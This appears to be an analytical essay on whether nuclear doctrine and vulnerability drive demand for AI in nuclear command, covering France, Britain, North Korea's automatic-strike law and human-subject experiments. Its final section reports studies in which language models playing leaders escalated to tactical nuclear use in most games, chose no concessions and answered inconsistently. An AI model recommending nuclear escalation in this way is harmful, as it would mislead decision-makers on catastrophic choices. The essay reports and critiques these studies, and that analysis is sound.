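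France has allowed first use for decades without an operational network of warning satellites, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that first-use states need early warning most. It now wants such a network, and Macron has spoken of a glaring lack in Europe of the conventional capabilities that support deterrence, including early warning. He promoted JEWEL, a European programme to detect missiles from space. JEWEL supports Saltini's prediction less than it first appears to, because the French Ministry of the Armed Forces describes its purpose as detecting conventional ballistic missiles and, if necessary, helping to intercept them. France wants to be able to survive a missile bombardment without having to consider nuclear weapons. The same satellites would detect nuclear missiles too, so the stated purpose does not rule out a nuclear role later.

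### What they want from AI

Macron's speech does not mention AI, and neither does the French brochure or *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, a guide the British government published in August 2026. Governments rarely discuss the details of their nuclear command systems, so these omissions show little about what they use.

Saltini found two reasons for France's silence on AI in 2023. French specialists thought AI was too immature for serious treatment in doctrine, and the French debate on deterrence is so conservative that raising AI could look like tampering with a settled balance. The first reason is less convincing now, but the second doesn't depend on technology and could last much longer. France worries more that other nuclear states will rely too heavily on AI, or use it unethically, than about its own use of AI.

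French officials have discussed AI mostly for the armed forces in general. The uses they mention include cross-checking intelligence from many sources, comparing courses of action, spotting anomalies and protecting networks from cyberattack. British officials mention fusing data, identifying objects and supporting planning. The use closest to rapid decision support is software that predicts enemy actions and suggests responses in real time. In her survey of the British literature, Saltini attributes that idea to outside experts and cites no official source for it.

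Maintenance may matter more than any of these. A navy with four submarines can keep one at sea only if repairs stay on schedule. If each boat were unfit for sea half the time, independently of the others, all four would be unfit about 6% of the time. If software that predicted failures reduced each boat's downtime to a third of the time, all four would be unfit only about 1% of the time. The real risk is lower because navies stagger their repairs, but according to the British guide, the navy is trying to shorten both maintenance periods and patrols. Neither government has said that it uses AI for this on its missile submarines.

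Britain is willing to let machines act fast outside its nuclear force. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) makes teams of people and machines the default for military AI, and states that "more autonomous" does not necessarily mean "more capable". But it also argues that a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons may need defences that open fire faster than a person could react. Britain built its nuclear force so that the force's survival would not depend on reacting within seconds.

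In 2022 Britain also committed to keeping human political control of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI in its strategic systems. Ministers have since repeated this almost word for word. UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes* reports one such statement by Lord Coaker, a defence minister, who added that research on the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way. Another minister, Pollard (2026), gave parliament the same assurance in March 2026 in *Nuclear Weapons* and declined to give details.

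Britain's wording, "political control", leaves room for AI in the nuclear system because it most naturally refers to the prime minister's decision, whereas the American promise also covers steps that inform the president. The prime minister could keep full political control while relying on an assessment written by software. France has also promised human control, and both countries have made a joint pledge with the United States.

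The 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for much wider use of AI across the British forces, but its nuclear decisions were mainly about hardware. Britain will build four new submarines and a new warhead, and buy at least 12 F-35A aircraft that could carry American nuclear bombs in a crisis. The United States would keep control of the bombs, so the aircraft do not give the prime minister a new weapon to use quickly.

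The Council on Geostrategy's *Rebuilding the ladder* argues that a single submarine on patrol suited a post-Cold War order that no longer exists, and considers ways to strengthen Britain's nuclear force. If Britain acquired several kinds of nuclear weapon, it would have more use for software that compares options. For now the government rejects that approach. In another written answer, in May 2026, Pollard said Britain does not divide its nuclear weapons into strategic and tactical ones or see them as a warfighting capability.

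### Dispersed French aircraft

Macron announced in March that France would build more warheads, the first increase since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*. He didn't say how many, and he said France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal, which it had put at fewer than 300 warheads since 2008.

He also introduced "forward deterrence" (*dissuasion avancée*). Under it, allies can join French nuclear exercises, support French nuclear operations with conventional forces, and temporarily host aircraft from France's strategic air force. *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), from the Polish government-funded think tank OSW, lists Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden as possible hosts. Norway had also shown interest by June. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) says the aim is to give partners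 a greater stake while France keeps command and control. Macron ruled out sharing the decision to use nuclear weapons, the planning or the definition of vital interests.

Dispersing Rafales to allied bases could create pressure for speed that the submarines do not. A ballistic missile fired from Russia's Kaliningrad region could reach a base in northern Poland in about five minutes, so a French president who had sent Rafales there might have to get them into the air at the first warning or lose them.

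Even so, France can send the aircraft up without committing to a nuclear attack, because they can come back. Spreading them across more bases can also make the air force harder to destroy. France now keeps its nuclear fighters mainly at three air bases. If an enemy had a 90% chance of destroying the aircraft at any one base, independently of the others, it would have a 73% chance of destroying all of them at three bases, but only a 53% chance at six. Bases near Russia would be easier to hit than this assumes. But if France lost every aircraft, it would still have its submarines, so the case for an early nuclear launch would remain weak.

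The new arrangement will probably increase the need for communications more than the need for speed. Orders will have to reach aircraft at foreign airfields, perhaps partly over allied networks, and Macron said the partnerships would need dedicated means of communication. AI that protects those links would be useful. The larger danger may be that Russia misreads the deployments. Like China's DF-26, Rafales can carry conventional or nuclear weapons, so Russia could not be sure what their arrival in Poland meant.

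### If AI could find the submarines

Britain and France can take their time over a nuclear decision only if their very few missile submarines stay hidden. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) notes that a submarine is usually almost defenceless once an enemy has found it, and that detection still relies mainly on sound. AI is well suited to detection because it can pick out faint, regular machine noise from the sounds of the sea, and can combine reports from underwater microphones, drones, ships and satellites that no human team could compare in time. In 2020 Roger Bradbury and colleagues at the Australian National University judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s, despite countermeasures. The House of Lords and the Livermore laboratory have since raised similar concerns.

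The size of the ocean is the main reason for doubt. Suppose a submarine could be anywhere in 5 million square kilometres, and each sensor can hear it from 10 kilometres away. An enemy would need about 16,000 sensors to cover the area. If AI doubled the range, the enemy would need about 4,000, but in open water the AI would have to recognise a sound about a quarter as strong. If each of those 4,000 sensors raised one false contact a month, the enemy would have more than 130 a day to investigate, in waters where British, French and American forces would be hunting its ships and drones.

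In February 2009 the British submarine *Vanguard* and the French submarine *Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either crew having heard the other. The collision shows how quiet these boats were even at very close range, though sensors and software have improved a great deal since then.

Other methods could avoid the problem of noise. Nuclear reactors give off antineutrinos, particles that pass through seawater and submarine hulls almost unhindered. An earlier American scientific review was fairly negative about using them to find submarines, but the 2026 paper reopens the question because detectors have improved. Detection in the open ocean still looks difficult. By a rough calculation, a thousand-tonne detector 10 kilometres from a 150-megawatt submarine reactor at full power would register one or two antineutrinos a day, leaving AI almost no signal to separate from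 noise. In a day, a submarine moving at walking pace would travel more than 100 kilometres.

A breakthrough in tracking submarines is more likely near the coast. Every British missile submarine leaves from the Clyde and every French one from Île Longue, near Brest, so an enemy could wait outside and try to follow. It might need to follow only one submarine to threaten a country's whole force at sea. Britain protects its missile submarines with attack submarines, whose crews could use AI to notice a pursuer, so either side might gain the advantage.

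Greater fear of detection would lower the threshold for an early launch. The table sets both F, the loss from launching on a false alarm, and the value of being able to retaliate at 1,000. It assumes that an enemy who has found the only submarine on patrol will sink it when the attack begins.

| Chance that the enemy has found the submarine | Probability of attack that would justify launching |
|---|---|
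| 0.1% | 0.999 |
| 5% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.67 |

At 5%, the crisis alarm from the earlier examples would be reason enough to launch. Britain would first have to stop keeping its missiles at several days' notice to fire, and no public evidence suggests that it is considering this. There is also no public evidence that anyone can reliably track British or French missile submarines on patrol, though a navy that could do so would keep it secret.

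Sending out another submarine would be a safer response. If an enemy had an independent 5% chance of finding each boat, its chance of finding both would be 0.25%. A new detection method would probably work against both, so the real gain would be smaller. Britain and France agreed in the Northwood Declaration of July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, which might allow them to plan patrols together. With four boats each, neither country could keep several at sea for long, but France reportedly had three out at once in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine.

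## North Korea: pre-emption and automatic retaliation

Britain and France can wait before retaliating because an enemy cannot find their submarines. North Korea is not known to keep a missile submarine on regular patrol, and it would deliver most of its nuclear weapons on land-based missiles that are within easy reach of South Korean and American forces. It is also the only nuclear-armed state with a published law requiring an automatic nuclear strike.

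### What the law permits and what it requires

North Korea's parliament passed the law in September 2022, and the state news agency published it in KCNA's *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (2022). CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists its five conditions for nuclear use:

- an attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction
- a nuclear or conventional strike on the leadership or the nuclear command
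- a lethal attack on important strategic targets
- an operational need to stop a war from spreading or to seize the initiative in it
- a catastrophic threat to the state and the safety of its people

The first three also apply if an attack seems imminent. North Korea could therefore use nuclear weapons because it expected a conventional missile to hit Kim Jong Un's headquarters. Russia's doctrine refers to "reliable data" on a launch, while the North Korean law requires only that someone has "judged" an attack to be "on the horizon". *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) quotes that phrase from the official English text.

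North Korea's doctrine permits pre-emption, but it requires a nuclear strike if a hostile attack puts the command system "in danger". That strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan "decided in advance". A longer quotation in We Are The Mighty, a US military news site, lists "the starting point of provocation and the command" among the targets. Because the system only has to be in danger, the requirement could apply while Kim was still alive.

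Analysts disagree about how new this was. CSIS considered it a marked departure from the 2013 law, which referred to deterring and answering attacks by a nuclear state. Davenport thought the central strategy had not changed since 2013, though she identified the automatic clause as new. North Korean officials had threatened pre-emptive nuclear strikes for years before 2022, so the disagreement is mostly about how much it matters to put such threats into law.

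North Korea's parliament revised the constitution in March 2026. Under the new Article 89, Kim commands the nuclear forces as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, the top government body, and "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, prints the article in *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026). South Korea's government released a copy of the constitution in May, and Pyongyang published its own in November. The two match, according to Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026).

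Article 89 of the constitution does not require retaliation if someone assassinates Kim, though Sinkewicz (2026), in *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike*, relays a Telegraph story that the constitution now does. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, attributes the automatic strike to a "revised" article of the nuclear law, but the words it quotes match the 2022 text, and no amendment to that clause is public.

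According to the Institute for the Study of War, Article 89 is North Korea's first mention of delegating nuclear command. 38 North, a US website on North Korea, considers it highly probable in its *Quick Take* (2026) that Article 89 only publicises existing plans. 38 North is probably right, because a plan for an automatic strike must allow somebody or something to carry it out without Kim.

### A small force under a single leader

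*North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) puts the North's arsenal at 60 to 100 weapons. South Korea has long planned to destroy as many of them as possible before they can be fired. Its Kill Chain plan calls for conventional strikes on the North's missiles, and possibly its senior leaders, if an attack appears imminent. A companion plan, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, targets the leadership after an attack. *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, a 2022 Reuters analysis carried by The Business Standard, reports that in 2017 the Trump administration privately updated its own plans for a decapitation strike. Kim named Kill Chain in his speech on the new law.

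Kim could in principle order a launch before, during or after an attack, but launching during one is barely possible. North Korea has no known satellites for detecting missile launches, and a ballistic missile fired from 300 kilometres away would arrive in about five minutes. A stealth fighter would take about 20 minutes to cover the same distance, but North Korean radar might never detect it. North Korea's doctrine covers the other two times, with pre-emption before an attack and automatic retaliation after one.

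Suppose, using invented numbers, that North Korea has 80 weapons and missile defences stop three-quarters of those it fires. If it fires first, 20 get through. If it waits and loses 80% of its weapons on the ground, it can fire the remaining 16, and four get through. If its leader is also killed and nobody else can order a launch, none get through. The example shows two separate fears, losing the weapons and losing the only person who can order their use. Delegating launch authority addresses the second fear by allowing those four weapons to get through even if the leader is dead, but only firing first would get the other 16 through.

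Both fears push Kim towards a similar command system. Whether a force must fire before an attack arrives or after its leader has died, it needs warheads already fitted, targets already chosen and few people to consult. The Institute for the Study of War adds that North Korea is dispersing its weapons to keep them safe, and that launchers in remote areas may lose contact with headquarters. Those launchers would then be useless unless their crews had some authority to act alone.

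Yarynich argued that a reliable way to retaliate, such as the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, should reduce the pressure to strike first. Delegating launch authority should reduce the pressure that comes from North Korea's fear of losing its leader, but it does not stop South Korea's Kill Chain from destroying the launchers.

A pre-emptive attack with twenty nuclear explosions would almost certainly bring an American response that ended Kim's rule, so it makes sense only if he believes he is about to lose everything anyway. Watanabe (2024), in *North Korea's Doctrine of Nuclear Preemption*, a commentary from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, suspects that the doctrine is mainly for intimidation. Russia can threaten to escalate wars it has already started, but North Korea's conventional forces are too weak for it to start one credibly. North Korea can avoid this problem by threatening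 to open a war with nuclear strikes on military bases, which leaves South Korean cities as the next target to threaten. Watanabe's account is persuasive, but North Korea still has to train its forces to carry out the threat if it wants to be believed.

To pre-empt an attack, North Korea would need good warning of it. Watanabe points out that it would have to follow American and allied movements at bases in Japan, South Korea and Guam, and that reconnaissance satellites could help. An obvious use of AI would be to count aircraft and spot unusual activity in the satellite images. But a single imaging satellite in low orbit passes over a given base perhaps once or twice a day, so fighters could load, take off and reach Pyongyang between passes. The allies' regular exercises also look much like preparations for war. North Korea's doctrine gives it a strong reason to want AI that forecasts attacks,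 but the country has little data for such a system to use.

The North Korean case can't show whether doctrine or vulnerability drives the demand for AI. Saltini argues from first use, and Horowitz and colleagues argue from second-strike fears, but both arguments predict that North Korea would want speed and automation. North Korea's doctrine also seems to be a product of its vulnerability.

### What "automatic" could mean

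The law does not explain how an automatic strike would work. There are several possibilities, and the public evidence for each is limited.

| Arrangement | What happens if an attack kills Kim | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A successor decides | A senior official confirms the death and orders the strike | Article 89 allows delegation; some analysts expect this |
| Orders given in advance | Officers fire once certain conditions hold, such as lost contact | Fits a plan "decided in advance"; nothing direct |
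| Technical trigger | Sensors and software send the order | None |
| Threat only | Nobody has clear authority, and officers improvise | Nobody outside can rule it out |

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters in 2022 that he expected organisational steps, such as a senior party official whose confirmation of Kim's death would release the weapons, and that a technical system seemed unlikely "for the moment". The party has since revised its charter to let its Politburo decide "critical issues" in wartime. *Korean Peninsula Update, September 9, 2026* (Ha, 2026) interprets this as an effort to strengthen nuclear command. "Critical issues" could include a decision to retaliate, but the phrase does not mention nuclear weapons.

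A technical trigger would be harder to build safely in North Korea than in the Soviet Union. Perimeter's sensors detect nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. The North Korean clause also covers conventional attacks on the command system. A few conventional bombs on a bunker would not produce such a distinctive signal, so the main evidence of an attack would be that headquarters had stopped answering.

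In a war, losing contact with Kim would be weak evidence that he had been killed. Suppose that on a given day of fighting there is a 5% chance that the enemy kills him, which always cuts the communication links, and a 50% chance that jamming, hacking or bomb damage cuts them while he is alive. If the links are cut, the probability that he has died is only about 10%, so a machine or an officer that treated silence as proof of his death would usually be wrong. AI could make a better estimate by combining seismic readings, radio traffic and reports from other units.

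The risk of a mistaken launch also rises with the number of people who can order one. If one official had a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that Kim was dead, twenty launch commanders who each had the same chance and judged independently would have about an 18% chance of producing at least one mistaken launch. Article 89 is therefore somewhat reassuring, because it names a central command organisation and not the launch units. According to Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, Kim appoints the organisation's members. But a central organisation in Pyongyang might not survive an attack that killed him.

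The Institute for the Study of War finds it unclear whether Kim would really delegate. Horowitz and colleagues count fear of a coup among the motives for automation. That fear might lead Kim to prefer a machine, though he would then have to trust the people who built and maintained it. He might also be bluffing.

Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, told The News that "Iran was the wake-up call", referring to the American and Israeli strikes that killed much of Iran's leadership in 2026. Those strikes may explain why Pyongyang gave delegation more prominence this year, but they can't explain the automatic clause, which predates them by more than three years.

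### The nuclear trigger

North Korean state media first named the country's combined nuclear command system, *Haekpangasoe* or "nuclear trigger", in March 2023, after a simulated nuclear counterattack. They reported that rocket units in an April 2024 drill practised switching to a nuclear counterattack when they received the state's highest nuclear alarm. The units then fired 600-millimetre rockets at an island target.

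Descriptions of the system have put more emphasis on automation as they have been retold. QOSHE's *North Korea Codifies Nuclear Statehood and Hostile ‘Two-State’ Relations* (2026), a copy of an article from The Diplomat, summarises the official report on the party congress of February 2026. In that summary, the system is meant to let the country use its nuclear forces promptly and accurately at any moment. The article infers a "more automated" structure from the word "trigger" in the system's name. A month later, the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *The Ninth WPK Congress* (2026) described the system as designed for "automated and prompt nuclear responses". The name is weak evidence of automation, since a person normally pulls a trigger.

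In his report to the congress, printed in Pictorial Korea's *Democratic People’s Republic of Korea Special Issue* (2026), Kim praised a "more sophisticated nuclear weapons operation system" and "sensitive responsiveness". He said these allowed the country to carry out various response plans "according to our judgement and purpose", which sounds more like leaders choosing a response than automatic retaliation. A separate passage on planned weapons lists "AI unmanned attack systems", better reconnaissance satellites, anti-satellite weapons and electronic warfare to paralyse enemy command centres, but does not connect AI with nuclear command. State media published only a summary of the proceedings, as 38 North's *Expert Takes on North Korea’s Ninth Party Congress* (2026) cautions, so the full plans may contain more.

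Outsiders can track the missiles North Korea fires in these drills but cannot see the launch orders. Han interprets the exercises as showing "advanced proficiency" in command and in authenticating orders, a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. The units launch on a planned day, often with Kim watching, so the drills do not show that their communication links would survive jamming or that anyone could act without him. It is unknown whether the system contains any AI, or even much automation.

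### The search for launchers

In 2018 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon was developing AI to find hidden mobile missiles and that one pilot project focused on North Korea. By late 2025 South Korea had put five military reconnaissance satellites into orbit, which together are meant to view the North about every two hours. How much AI either country now uses to process such images for Kill Chain is not public.

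Faster image analysis could make it possible to hit a launcher before it fires, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a launcher leaves its tunnel and needs 20 minutes in the open before it fires, and satellites pass every two hours. If analysts take 15 minutes to find it in an image, and the decision to strike and the attacking missile's flight take another ten, the strike always comes too late. If AI cuts the analysis to two minutes, the strike takes 12 minutes in all. It then arrives in time if a satellite passes during the launcher's first eight minutes in the open, which happens about one time in fifteen. Drones overhead would improve those odds considerably.

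North Korea's simplest response is for its crews to spend less time in the open. If they cut their 20 minutes to 12, the allied advantage in this example disappears. But they can do that only if they leave the tunnel with the warhead attached, the target loaded and permission to fire already given or very quick to obtain. Faster allied targeting therefore gives Kim another reason to have the nuclear decision made earlier and further down the chain of command. He could also attack the satellites or jam the links, and the weapons on his list suggest that he is interested in both.

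South Korea's Kill Chain is also a pre-emptive plan, so each side is preparing to strike when it thinks the other is about to. As with China's mobile launchers, launchers dispersed out of fear can look like launchers preparing to fire, and finding them faster does not help a South Korean commander tell the difference. North Korea also treats steps that its opponents call defensive as provocations. In September 2026 it warned that closer American and South Korean cooperation against weapons of mass destruction could trigger a nuclear response, according to Reddy's *North Korea warns US-ROK WMD cooperation could trigger nuclear response* (2026).

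The case for threatening Kim personally is that he values his own survival above almost anything, so the threat should deter him from starting a nuclear war. But it can restrain him only while he controls the weapons. If it also persuades him to let others launch after his death, a conventional strike that killed him would leave the decision to officers who had just lost their leader and perhaps contact with one another. South Korea has a stronger case for hunting launchers than for threatening Kim, since destroying a launcher prevents it from being used to hit Seoul, but hunting launchers also gives North Korea a reason to fire sooner.

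## Experiments with officials, officers and language models

North Korea's threat of an automatic strike helps Kim only if it makes his enemies more cautious. Its effect on South Korean planners is unknown, but *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested a similar Russian threat on British citizens and members of parliament.

### A threat that a computer would carry out

Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In one version Putin controls the launch, and in the other he has announced that AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions add that British and American intelligence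 have confirmed the order. Some respondents instead read a vaguer threat, which they found less believable and were more willing to defy.

Automation made a further difference, though not the same one in each sample. The table compares the automated threat with the ordinary explicit one.

| Sample | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed defying Putin, against 10.9% |
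| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | In the expected direction, but not statistically significant |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference, at about 39% for both | Support for defying Putin about 9 points lower |

Schwartz and Horowitz reason that a computer would not hold back from a nuclear launch because it is suicidal, so people should be more likely to believe its threats and therefore give way. Only the first sample's results clearly fit both parts of this argument. Participants in the second sample believed the automated threat more but did not give way significantly more. The MPs gave way more, although they did not find the threat more believable.

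The paper acknowledges the inconsistency and suggests two explanations for the MPs' responses. Automation may have made them less sure of the risk, so they chose to avoid the worst case. Or they may have thought it would be easier to justify backing down to voters if the threat was automated and unprecedented. The study tested neither explanation. With only 117 MPs, the result could also be due to chance. Each MP also read both versions, so they could see what the researchers were comparing.

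Participants in the first sample also read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this line from the later studies because a real system might include a human override. If the line explains the first sample's stronger result, a state that kept an override would gain less from automating.

NATO would be fighting with conventional weapons in this scenario, so Putin is threatening first use. The experiment therefore tests one reason a first-use state might want automation, which is that its threats are otherwise hard to believe. A state that promises only to retaliate has less need of automation for this purpose. But the study measured how the targets react, not whether any government would want the system. It also told respondents that the system was switched on, which a real government would struggle to prove. Even so, between 42% and 47% of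 the first sample, depending on the version, supported defying Putin.

An automated nuclear threat seems to provoke little more backlash than an ordinary explicit one. In a 2025 draft of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz found that the automated threat made the public see Russia as more threatening than the vague threat did, and more willing to spend money on defence. In the published version, they report no such difference between the automated threat and the ordinary explicit one. The backlash therefore probably comes from making an explicit nuclear threat at all, although respondents may already have been too alarmed for automation to add much.

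Fear of accidents might still deter a government from building an automated system. The public thought an accidental Russian launch was more likely with the automated system, by over 13 points in the first sample. The MPs saw no significant difference, which is less reassuring because politicians would decide whether to build one.

### Officers who can check the machine

A person in the loop adds safety only by catching the machine's mistakes. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured how often future officers catch such mistakes. They tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

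Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. The rates for trials in which it was wrong are a better measure of how often people accept an AI's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues estimate these rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

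In a crisis, alarms from the sensitive warning system described earlier are as likely to be false as real. If an officer passed on every real alarm and only 8.3% of the false ones, the probability that an alarm he passed on was real would rise from 0.50 to about 0.92. At the civilians' rate, it would rise to about 0.85. Such a check is worthwhile, but both probabilities are well below the 0.999 that a state with secure forces should require before launching.

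Nuclear warning officers may not do as well as the cadets, who could see the aircraft themselves. An officer with a single fused display has nothing to check it against. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and cared little whether it was a human or an AI. Relying on a tested adviser makes sense for identifying aircraft, because engineers can test a recogniser on thousands of known examples. A nuclear warning system would probably also be described as extensively tested, although nobody could have tested it on a real attack.

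The study recorded both groups as rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which probably overstates the risk that officers would ignore real warnings. Participants counted as following the advice only if they switched their answer. The researchers report 516 trials for the cadets, close to the roughly 524 they would have if they included every easy round with AI advice. They therefore seem to have counted people whose first answer was already right, and who had no reason to switch, as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may have kept their answers because they were confident.

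The experiment therefore reveals little about how often officers would dismiss a real attack, and it did not test whether they would notice an attack that the machine had missed. It also does not prove that military training made the difference, because the two surveys were three years apart and AI became much more familiar in between.

Doctrine would affect these results mainly through how much time it leaves for checking. The harder rounds combined time limits with obscured aircraft features, so the published comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

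### War games over a command system

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied groups instead of individuals. Their 580 players managed a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Some groups had a cyber exploit, a secret way to break into the other side's NC3, and some knew their own NC3 was vulnerable.

Groups that feared for their own command system did not rush to strike first, but they were more inclined to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it. This inclination is the best experimental support for the argument by Horowitz and colleagues that states turn to risky automation when they fear losing the ability to retaliate. Groups with an exploit were overconfident that they could disable the enemy's command system, which made counterforce attacks more tempting.

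The game tested vulnerability and opportunity, not declared doctrine. The exploit was a cyber weapon, not an AI system, but AI that seemed able to find every hidden missile launcher could plausibly create the same confidence.

### Language models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves, for 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from it. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

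In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because random accidents in the simulation made some choices more extreme. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one in six of its games without a deadline, but in all eight of its games with one. If this result carried over to real decisions, AI advice might be most dangerous in states whose posture leaves them little time to decide.

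There are good reasons to doubt that it carries over. Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time the models had to think about each move. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the briefing said that the side striking first would probably survive and that failing to pre-empt meant "certain destruction", so a model that attacked was following its briefing. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

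The scoring also favoured escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and threats of strategic nuclear attack counted fully only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The models could see territory change hands as they played. Their readiness to use nuclear weapons may therefore partly reflect competent play in a game that rewarded escalation.

Payne gave the two leaders different nuclear doctrines. One followed flexible response, which means matching the response to the scale of the attack. The other threatened massive retaliation, an overwhelming nuclear response even to a smaller attack. Neither promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The leaders also differed in temperament and military strength, so the games can't isolate the effect of doctrine.

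Payne's results hint that the doctrine briefings had a weak effect. Each model kept its own style whichever side it played. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over alliances, one copy had the massive-retaliation briefing, but neither copy went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

### Real states in the same crisis

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing doctrine by using real countries. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight language models 76 crisis scenarios. They put each of the nine nuclear-armed states in the decision-maker's role and kept the rest of the scenario the same. The models could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Each model answered every prompt five times.

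The table shows how often they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

| State making the decision | Declared position on first use | Average of all models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Allowed | 31.1% | 13.8% to 55.0% |
| Pakistan | Allowed | 19.9% | 8.9% to 34.6% |
| Russia | Allowed | 16.9% | 10.8% to 28.1% |
| France | Allowed | 16.8% | 9.0% to 26.6% |
| United Kingdom | Not ruled out | 13.8% | 8.5% to 22.4% |
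| China | No first use | 12.3% | 6.4% to 19.6% |
| India | No first use, with an exception | 11.2% | 6.0% to 16.3% |
| Israel | None declared | 11.2% | 7.1% to 18.0% |
| United States | Allowed in extreme circumstances | 9.6% | 5.5% to 12.6% |

The six states that allow or don't rule out first use average 18%, against about 12% for China and India. But North Korea accounts for much of that gap, and the United States has the lowest rate of all even though it allows first use. Military weakness fits the two extremes better than doctrine does. North Korea and Pakistan face much stronger conventional forces, while the United States has the strongest in the world. The models probably learned about doctrine and military strength from the same texts, so the two are as hard to separate here as in the real countries.

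Jensen and colleagues don't claim to know why the rates differ, and they note that some of the differences may be strategically appropriate. The rates also don't show whether a model broke a no-first-use promise, because they combine threats with actual use and don't separate first use from retaliation. Actual use made up less than 2% of every model's answers.

A smaller check gives some direct evidence that models take doctrine into account. The researchers reran 17 of the benchmark's prompts, including some on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, with an added option to reject all the listed answers. When China was the decision-maker, 25% of the responses cited its no-first-use policy, which the prompt had not mentioned. The rerun produced only 136 responses in total, so the 25% must represent very few. The check shows that models sometimes bring up a state's doctrine unprompted,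 but not whether they would follow it when doing so would harm the state's interests.

The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of country. With China as the decision-maker, GLM-4.7 chose nuclear options about three times as often as ERNIE 4.5, although Chinese companies developed both models. Across all the models, the rate with North Korea as the decision-maker was also about three times the rate with the United States.

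Individual models were inconsistent too. A model's five answers to the same crisis prompt all agreed only 43% of the time. About a quarter of the time (24%), the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. DeepSeek-V3.2, the least consistent model, mixed the two on 42% of its prompts. A planner who asked one of these models only once could easily mistake a chance answer for the one it usually gives.

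Alarming language had a smaller effect. The researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This significantly raised the rate of nuclear choices for three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points. The researchers did not test deadlines, so their result does not contradict Payne's.

The language of the prompt may also matter. All the benchmark's prompts were in English. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese. A Chinese or Russian command would presumably not work in English, so a model it used might behave differently than it did in this test.

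The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in an earlier war game between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive, but that game had no nuclear options. Newer models have since replaced those in Payne's games and the benchmark, so the exact rates are out of date. The problems of scoring, framing and inconsistency would affect tests of newer models too.

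### The same warning under different doctrines

No published experiment appears to have shown the same nuclear warning to people working under different doctrines. Such a test would not be difficult to design. Officers could all see the same alarm, raw data and software advice. Half would work for a state that promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and half for one that allows first use. Within each half, some officers' missiles could survive an attack and others' could not.

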